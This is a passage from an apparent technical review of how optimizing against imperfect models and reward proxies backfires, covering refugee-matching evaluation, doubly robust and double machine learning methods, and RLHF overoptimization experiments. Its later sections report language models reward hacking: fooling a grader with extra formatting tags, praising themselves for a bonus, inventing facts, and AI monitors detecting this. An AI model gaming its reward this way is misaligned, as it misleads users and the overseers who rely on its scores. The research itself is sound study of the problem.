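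Restricting the class of models can cause the same problem without any noise. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, the outcome rises in a straight line with the size of a treatment, then falls to zero. Suppose the peak is at 99% of the maximum treatment. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, has a mean squared error of 0.3% of the square of the peak outcome. It predicts that the maximum treatment will give 99.5% of the peak outcome, but the true outcome there is zero. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that a model with many inputs has more room for errors of this kind.

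When two features usually occur together, a reward model can also credit the wrong one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case where informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to reward length. Optimizing that reward then produces longer answers that are no better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that correcting the bias toward one feature may only move it to a correlated feature.

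### A simulation and a literature review

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a realistic version of refugee matching with 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of one number that depended on the refugee and one that depended on the location. With every location full, moving refugees between locations could not change the expected number employed. They trained each kind of model once, on 33,000 refugees, then used it to assign 250 new groups of 1,000.

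Using the same model to choose and evaluate the assignments produced an estimated gain of around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Random forests and the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of coefficients, also gave false gains, but smaller ones. The ranking of the methods changed in other versions of the simulation.

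The 60% figure includes both regularization bias and the ordinary optimizer's curse, because the model that chose the assignment also evaluated it. Bastani and colleagues think the trees did so badly because they were unstable. When the researchers evaluated the same assignments with models trained on resampled data, the false gain for the trees shrank but was still large. For the lasso it didn't shrink at all, which suggests a bias that recurs in every fit.

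The researchers set the true gain to zero, so the whole estimated gain is error. The simulation therefore shows that this way of evaluating assignments can produce estimated gains as large as the published ones even when the true gain is zero. It can't show that the published gains are false, and Bastani and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Their literature review covers papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that fit a model to data, use it to choose actions and report an improvement. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111 based on their titles and abstracts, and the researchers read those and kept 55. All but two estimated the improvement from a model's predictions. Of those 53, 35 used the same model to choose the actions and to estimate the improvement. Papers most often cited accuracy as the justification (25 papers), followed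 by stability (19). Only four trained the evaluation model on separate data.

This review shows how common the practice is among papers in one journal that advertise an improvement. Nobody re-estimated those improvements with a better method, so the review doesn't show how many of them are wrong.

### Correcting the model with real outcomes

If past assignments were random with known probabilities, an analyst can evaluate a new assignment without any model. *Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) uses only the refugees whose actual city matches the new assignment, and divides each one's outcome by the probability that they were sent to that city, so someone who went to A with a 1% chance counts as 100 people.

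*Augmented* inverse probability weighting (AIPW) starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching cases to correct them. Write μ for the model's prediction and π for the probability of a refugee's actual city. The estimate is the average over all refugees of

μ(new city) + (outcome − μ(actual city))/π,

where the second term counts only if the two cities match. In the ridge example, refugees with negative scores who went to A did worse than the model predicted. After weighting, the corrections average −0.18, which exactly cancels the false gain.

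To see what happens if the analyst's probability π̂ is also wrong, let *Q* be the true expected outcome in the new city. The second term then averages (π/π̂)(*Q* − μ), so the remaining bias is

(μ − *Q*)(1 − π/π̂).

The bias is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the probability. It is zero if either the model or the probability is correct, so statisticians call the method *doubly robust*. If the model's error and the relative error in the probability are both 0.1, the bias is 0.01.

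The correction adds variance because a few heavily weighted people determine it. The table shows the ridge example again, with the fitted model and the new assignment held fixed and separate refugees used for evaluation.

| Method | Bias | Expected squared error, 1,000 refugees | Expected squared error, 10,000 refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.18 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| IPW | 0 | 0.101 | 0.010 |
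| AIPW | 0 | 0.064 | 0.006 |

This is also a bias–variance tradeoff. With 1,000 refugees, the biased model has the lowest error, but AIPW is better beyond about 2,000. AIPW also does better than IPW in both columns, even though the model is wrong about A. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) reports that doubly robust estimates "virtually always" improve on IPW. With 1,000 refugees, the 95% confidence interval from AIPW is about half a point wide on each side, so the analyst can at least see that the data can't settle the question, which the model alone wouldn't show.

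### The same methods on real refugee data

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), the team that proposed the original matching algorithm in 2018, applied these methods to their own results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used the original models and assignments, with data from a large American resettlement agency. The observed employment rate was 33.7%, and the model's predictions implied a gain of 13.2 percentage points. The estimated gain was 9.6 points with AIPW (95% interval −4.5 to 23.6) and 14.2 points with IPW (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8). With newer data and a different model, the predicted gain was 8.4 points and the AIPW estimate was 8.5.

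Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original estimates were not too optimistic. They suggest that regularization may even have made the models understate the gains, by pulling the predictions for different locations toward the average. The recoded version of the ridge example shows that this is possible.

The similar estimates are evidence against a false gain as large as the simulated one, and most intervals in the other variants lie above zero. But the main AIPW interval includes both zero and a gain nearly twice the predicted one. The variants also use overlapping data from one agency, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

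### Double machine learning

The same correction works for many other quantities. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed it into a general method. Their leading example is

*Y* = θ*D* + *g*(*X*) + noise,

where θ is the effect of a treatment *D*, and *g*(*X*) is the effect of background characteristics. A simple approach is to estimate *g* with a regularized model, subtract the estimate *ĝ* from the outcome, and regress the rest on *D*. But regularization leaves part of *g* behind. If *D* is related to *X*, the regression attributes some of that remainder to the treatment. Writing *m*(*X*) for the expected treatment given *X*, the resulting bias is roughly the average of *m*(*X*)(*g*(*X*) − *ĝ*(*X*)), divided by the average of *D*². It is proportional to the error in *ĝ*.

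Double machine learning fits a second model, *m̂*, that predicts the treatment, and uses only the part of *D* that this model can't predict. The bias then depends on the average of

(*m̂*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))(*ĝ*(*X*) − *g*(*X*)),

a product of two errors. If both errors are about 0.1, their product is about 0.01. With 10,000 cases, sampling noise is typically of that size too, since it shrinks like one over the square root of the sample. The bias becomes negligible if both errors shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample. Regularization still biases *ĝ* itself, but this no longer has a first-order effect on θ.

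The method also needs cross-fitting, which estimates the two models on one part of the data and θ on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the two estimates of θ. Otherwise the models would be used to evaluate the same cases whose noise they may have fitted.

In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The task was to estimate the effect of eligibility for a workplace pension plan on a household's financial assets, and they set that effect at about $6,889.

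| Method | Bias ($) | Standard deviation ($) | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, with cross-fitting | 595 | 606 | 83% |
| IPW with estimated probabilities, with cross-fitting | 756 | 842 | 85% |
| AIPW without cross-fitting | 142 | 619 | 91% |
| AIPW with cross-fitting (double machine learning) | 47 | 627 | 95% |

Compared with the outcome model alone, double machine learning removed 92% of the bias and raised the standard deviation by only 3%. The increase was so small partly because there were just two treatments. The refugee data, by contrast, contain dozens of locations, some of which received fewer than 1% of refugees.

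These methods require every kind of person to have some chance of each treatment. When the assignment wasn't random, the data also have to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Ahrens and colleagues add that many standard machine learning methods have not been proven to reach the required accuracy, and that reasonable choices of method can lead to different conclusions.

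These methods also do not correct a target error. Resettlement agencies record employment after 90 days as a stand-in for how well a refugee is doing. AIPW can give an unbiased estimate of that employment rate even if a job after 90 days is a poor sign of a good match.

A better evaluation doesn't by itself improve the assignment. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same three researchers as the refugee simulation, proposes choosing assignments partly by how likely they are to show a clear gain under IPW. This steers the choice away from options that can't be evaluated with the available data.

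### When people respond to the rule

The optimizer can also be the person the model scores. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study this case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. In their model, an analyst fits a penalized regression to honestly reported data and publishes the rule. Later applicants know the rule and can change their reported characteristics at a cost.

Suppose that changing any characteristic by *a* costs *ca*²/2, and that the rule gives it a coefficient of β. The change raises the applicant's score by β*a*, so the best change is *a* = β/*c*. Adding up over all characteristics, the score rises by

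Σβ²/*c*.

With coefficients of 3 and 4 and *c* = 5, every applicant's score rises by 5, at a cost of 2.5 to the applicant. Ridge regression is equivalent to a cap on the sum of squared coefficients, so if that cap is *T*, the bias from manipulation is *T*/*c*. A heavier penalty lowers the cap and so *reduces* this bias. Shrinking both coefficients by a fifth would reduce it from 5 to 3.2.

Regularization therefore helps against these applicants, whereas in the refugee example it added the bias that the later optimizer exploited. But cross-validation on the honest data doesn't account for manipulation, so the penalty it selects is too light for the new applicants.

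Hennessy and Goodhart show that the analyst can do better than adding restraint. Every applicant's score rises by the same 5 points, so subtracting 5 from the rule's constant term removes the bias completely and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Applicants still have to manipulate, because anyone who didn't would now score too low. The analyst ignores this burden on applicants, and a planner who cared about it would choose a heavier penalty.

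If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, applicants with larger values make larger changes, so the coefficient itself has to fall. For a characteristic with an honest coefficient of 3 and *c* = 4, the right published coefficient is 2. Applicants then overstate the characteristic by half, which makes the effective coefficient 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as the honest one.

Both corrections follow from one procedure. For each candidate rule, the analyst works out how people would respond to it, changes the training data accordingly, and measures the rule's error on the changed data. The analyst then publishes the rule with the lowest error.

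This requires knowing the cost of manipulation. If half the applicants in the first example could not manipulate at all, the average score would rise by 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from every score would leave half of them 2.5 points too high and the other half 2.5 points too low. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimate a model of manipulation from data instead of assuming that the analyst knows the costs. Hennessy and Goodhart credit them with testing the method in a real-world experiment.

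## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Tracking a language model's true quality during training requires judging thousands of its outputs at every stage, and human judges are too slow and expensive for that. Many researchers therefore pick one large reward model, the *gold* model, and treat its score as the true reward. They use the gold scores to label pairs of outputs, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and optimize a language model against this proxy. The optimization never uses the gold score, but the researchers can check it as often as they like.

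*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the founding study of this kind. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, and they set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.

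The researchers optimized language models from the GPT-3 series in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The second method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty.

The table shows some answers that best-of-*n* selection with a 12-million-parameter proxy produced for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

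| Number of candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for a single question jumps around like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

### The shape of the curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from its starting value, was close to

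*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 candidates. Halving β would double both the peak score and the *d* at which it occurs.

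The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

When a proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the true value, the true value keeps growing in proportion to *d*, as in the earlier example of a KL penalty. The α term has this form. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term, which does not, mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

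Larger proxies and more data both helped. As proxies grew, α and β changed smoothly for best-of-*n*, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size and only β had to change. With more comparisons, the gold score rose higher and declined less. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. Four passes over those comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

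The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started from a higher gold score. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were similar.

### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning runs with KL penalties of various strengths. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to the base policy, but at any given distance from that policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. A developer could have got the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping early.

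In linear regression, ridge and early stopping also provably have nearly the same error at matching settings. Here, Gao and colleagues observed the equivalence with one algorithm, PPO, and a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They warn that it "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the base policy. They don't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

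The same experiments show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Labels that are right by construction

Every label in these experiments agrees with the gold model, so the true target is right by construction. A large enough proxy, trained on enough comparisons of every kind of output, would rank outputs as the gold model does. The proxies in the experiments make mistakes because they are trained on a limited number of comparisons, have limited capacity, and are applied to outputs unlike the labeled ones. The first two causes are the sampling noise and the bias of a restricted model class described earlier,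 and optimization makes both worse by moving toward outputs for which there are few labels. The same problem arose in the refugee example for the city that few refugees had gone to.

As expected, the gold score rises and then falls, like the farmer's true profit, which did so because of sampling noise alone. With more data, the score peaks after more optimization and less restraint is needed, as bias–variance theory predicts.

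We can learn little from these experiments about judges who are themselves wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because human labels can differ from what people want and their setup doesn't include this difference. In the riddle, for example, the usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as the better answer, and would count a proxy that agreed as accurate.

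Besides restraint, another remedy for the problem of unfamiliar outputs is to collect new labels as the model changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into *k* equal stages, and training a new proxy for each, would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*. They did not test this prediction.

Most of what researchers know about overoptimization comes from experiments in which the true reward is known. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic rewards because human evaluation is expensive and can't provide scores during training.

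### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). As described earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each output's old probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

reward = λ ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt.

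DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the usual loss for learning from comparisons. The constant cancels because the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so only the language model's own probabilities need to be trained.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization here too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven penalty weights. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

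Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the base policy. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the comparison data, then declined. IPO and larger models were less prone to this decline. A penalty on length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

Among models of the same size, the usual measures of training progress (loss and accuracy in predicting preferences) were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries.

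Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fact that very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the base policy gives equal probability. One label ranks answer 1 above answer 2, another ranks them the other way round, and no label covers answer 3. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two answers, so it is equally low whether the model gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and answer 3 the remaining 98%. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to outputs that were not in the data.

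GPT-4 judged these summaries but did not supply the training labels, so its disagreements with the labelers could account for some of the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a gold model both to label the training data and to judge the summaries. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on the same kind of summaries, still showed overoptimization.

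They blame the form of DPO's restraint. Its loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty near the base policy, but the term is computed from the base policy's outputs. Once the model writes different outputs, the term no longer restrains it properly. To fix this, they weight each pair of answers by how likely the current model is to write them, relative to the base policy. They cap these weights, which vary a lot, accepting some bias to reduce variance. A moderate cap worked best.

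With a weak penalty, plain DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, as did versions with a length penalty or an added term for imitating good answers. The weighted version stayed much closer to the base policy and did not decline. With a stronger penalty, it moved further from the base policy than the others and performed better. This suggests that its advantage did not come simply from stronger restraint of the same kind. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to early stopping, because pairs that the current model is unlikely to write get almost no weight, and the updates fade.

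On a separate dialogue task, the ranking of methods depended on the judge. DPO with a length penalty ranked second of five according to a trained reward model, with a win rate of 83.9%, but last according to GPT-4, with 58.0%. The weighted version ranked first with both judges.

### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty measures distance from a reference model, normally the base policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested replacing this reference with the current model every 200 training steps. Other researchers had introduced such resets to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward late in training.

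The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and about 278,000 labeled pairs of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary above the reference summary.

| Model | Base policy | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
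| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal, and the smallest Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

If training always reached the best policy for the current reference, resets would only weaken the penalty. The first cycle would multiply each output's probability by exp(reward/λ), and each later cycle would multiply it by the same factor again. After *k* cycles the total factor would be exp(*k* × reward/λ), the same as from a single run with a penalty of λ/*k*. Five cycles with λ = 0.3 would therefore be equivalent to one run with λ = 0.06.

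Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the calculation predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No constant penalty they tried did as well as resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering λ on a schedule that matched the calculation worked better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

They attribute this to how training reaches the reward. During each cycle, the proxy reward rose quickly and leveled off. Then the *gradient norm* fell, meaning that small changes to the model's parameters had less effect on the proxy reward. The proxy's error on the model's current outputs, measured with gold labels, fell at the same time. Each new cycle therefore started from a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the new reference kept the model near it. Lowering the penalty while keeping the old reference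 doesn't have this effect.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational, and the detailed measurements come from a single 1-billion-parameter model. But the mechanism implies that longer cycles should work better, because the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward levels off, and longer cycles did work better.

### Penalizing steep gradients

If the proxy is accurate in flat regions, a developer could aim for them directly. *Gradient regularization* maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of the squared gradient norm. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients indicates the direction of flatter regions. The procedure does not limit the distance from the base policy.

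The argument for it assumes that similar outputs have similar true rewards. Suppose two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but by more than 2 in proxy reward. Under the standard model of preferences, a judge would prefer either one between 38% and 62% of the time. The proxy implies that the judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer more than 88% of the time, so it must be wrong by at least 26 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues prove that flat optima make such pairs rarer, though their proof is for continuous actions and text is discrete.

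The experiment tested the method on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so it served as the gold model. Every method also used early stopping. The table shows win rates against reference answers for Qwen models of three sizes.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
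| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, while resets lost most of the advantage they had in the summarization task. In three repetitions with the 1.5B model, gradient regularization came first twice and resets came first once, in the run with the most accurate proxy.

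Gradient regularization did less well on the summarization task itself. In small tests with one random seed each, it took the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to at most 58.4%, below the 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets. These tests compared versions of gradient regularization with one another, so they don't show which method is best, but they are evidence against treating gradient regularization as a general replacement for the others.

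Ackermann and colleagues also used school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. A small language model, given the correct answer, graded each solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these grades without restraint fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with gradient regularization 67.8%. A smaller model trained without restraint learned to fool the grader by adding extra brackets and formatting tags.

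The grader has a fixed weakness that, unlike sampling noise, more grades from it wouldn't remove. Restraint still helped a lot. When a program checked the answers instead, a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularization raised it to 56.2%.

Gradient regularization should help only with errors that change sharply between similar outputs. If a grader slightly favored longer answers, the error would change gradually with length, and the method might even steer toward it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may have optima that are flat but wrong, though they did not observe any.

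### A larger share of reward without quality behind it

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the gold-reward experiment with newer models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models and checked the results with judges from an unrelated family. Their main measure is the share of the gain in proxy score not matched by a gain in gold score, with both scores in standard deviations.

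With a light KL penalty, the gold score leveled off instead of falling, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gold gain. A large unmatched share doesn't by itself indicate harm. If errors are normal and independent of the true value, and the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of *r*, the share is 1 − *r* at any selection strength, and further selection still helps. In one of the runs, however, the share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, which constant random error can't explain.

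More data helped here as well. In best-of-64 selection, the average share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The strength of the penalty mattered less in the range tested. The gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with a very weak penalty, and by at most 0.007 with penalties ten and fifty times as strong.

Although the proxies were trained on correct labels, they made large, consistent errors as well as random ones. The researchers trained one proxy from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model on labels from the same source, and chose a pair with equal accuracy. Neither could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Models trained against the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual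 questions unanswered. Since reinforcement learning used only one proxy of each kind, the difference might come from the model families or from chance variation in training.

Two common remedies did worse than the KL penalty alone, which gave a win rate of 66.6% over the starting model. Adding a length penalty lowered this to 60.4%, and using the lower of two proxies' scores lowered it to 61.4%. Auditing a random 20% of outputs raised it to 71.4%. Each audit replaced the proxy score with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the output by too much. Audits bring information about the true target into training, so they are not a form of restraint.

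### Does the form of restraint matter, or only its amount?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only determined how far training went, whereas Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved the gold score at the same proxy reward. The two results are compatible, because resets seem to change the path that training takes. In the earlier study, runs with and without a penalty reached the same gold scores at the same distances, as if they followed one path and stopped at different points. Similarly, in the example with nitrogen and potassium, reducing the overall dose could not do what leaving out the potassium would have done.

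*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, points to a reason why a KL penalty affects the path so little. Under the best policy for a given penalty, two outputs that started out equally likely differ in probability only because of their proxy rewards. If one scores higher by 1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.5, it becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, even if it is worse. A larger λ brings the ratio closer to 1 but never reverses it. The penalty has the same effect whether the difference in score is well supported by data or a mistake.

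Distance from the base policy therefore doesn't fully measure risk. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change to the policy can concentrate on a flaw near the starting point, while a large one may lead to a region where the proxy is accurate. Improving the proxy can also help at a fixed distance. Of the three reward models compared in a best-of-*n* test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard one gave its selected answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

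There is fairly good evidence that the form of regularization matters, but much less agreement about which form is best. Resets did very well on summaries, but on general instructions they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the largest model. Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing one of the methods and tuned its strength in settings where they could measure the true reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives another reason for caution: many regularizers other than the KL penalty have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

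The right restraint also depends on the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty greatly improved the result with the ordinary model, but training with the pessimistic one worked better without the penalty. This was presumably because the pessimistic model already discouraged the policy from straying where data were scarce, so the penalty mainly prevented real improvements.

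## Experiments with a systematic error in the reward

The proxies in the gold-reward experiments learned from correct labels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward that is wrong in a consistent direction by adding a known error to it. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses language models as judges to score answers against written criteria. One judge scores each answer normally, and the researchers treat this score as the true reward. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 if it does. Training maximizes the sum, so the bonus is a target error.

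The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on two task sets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (following instructions). On each set they tested four bonuses, for particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy score kept rising while the true reward leveled off or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Those features are rare in those tasks, and the researchers suspect that the model would have needed much longer to find them.

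They dated the onset of this exploitation to when the average bonus had reached about a fifth of its maximum and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and kept the most frequent result. The benchmark in the table is HealthBench for the first set of tasks and IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the second.

| Training tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
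|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

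Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench, so training on four of the six exploited rewards made it worse.

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Features that accompany good answers become more frequent as the model improves, so the model learns early that they earn a bonus. Self-praise mostly accompanied bad answers. The model took longest to learn that self-praise earned a bonus, but its performance then fell the most. There were only six runs, but this pattern makes sense because a model can only collect a bonus for self-praise by moving toward answers that tend to be worse.

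Another AI judge might miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the model trained on VerInstruct to praise itself got 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus got 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits misled this judge too.

### A smaller bonus or a stronger penalty

Reducing the bonus delayed the onset but didn't prevent it. For particular words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. For the fixed format on VerInstruct, it came at steps 262, 301 and 316 with the same bonuses. Once the format had reached 20% of answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The researchers attribute this slow spread to the difficulty of the format. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the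 other features.

Wang and colleagues describe the training objective as KL-regularized but don't give the weight of the penalty or compare different weights. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives some idea of what a stronger penalty could do. With a weight of λ, a bonus of 0.5 for a feature unrelated to the true reward multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(0.5/λ). If 1% of the base policy's answers praise themselves, the share rises to 60% at λ = 0.1 but only to 1.6% at λ = 1. However, the stronger penalty holds back real improvements just as much.

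### Stopping before the onset

Before the onset, few answers earn the bonus, so a rising proxy score mostly reflects better answers. A developer who stopped training then would keep those gains and avoid the later damage, but the right step is hard to choose. Stopping every run before step 68 would have been safe in all six settings, but the HealthBench run with self-praise would have lost almost 400 steps of useful training.

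The proxy score doesn't reveal the onset, because it rises both before and after it. An increase of 0.1 could mean that the answers got better by 0.1, or that another fifth of them now earn the bonus. Held-out prompts don't help, because the same judges score them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI monitors could tell from training logs when the exploitation began, without access to the true reward. A simple monitor read three answers, along with the model's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A version that was also given the proxy score missed it in three runs too, and its errors on the other runs totaled 300 steps, compared with 217 for the simple monitor.

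An agent that could choose which steps to compare, and count how often phrases appeared, detected all six. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. It worked from complete logs, so a developer could use it to choose which saved version of the model to return to. It succeeded by comparing the answers themselves over time and recognizing that a growing habit was a shortcut, which is a judgment about the true target.

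### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Thomas Coste and colleagues, tested this with ensembles of small reward models and 25% random noise in the training labels. With a light KL penalty, performance stayed close to its best through 10,000 steps of training, and the researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. The benefit also held with 35% noise. But random label noise doesn't consistently favor one kind of answer, so the experiments tested averaging under conditions that suit it.

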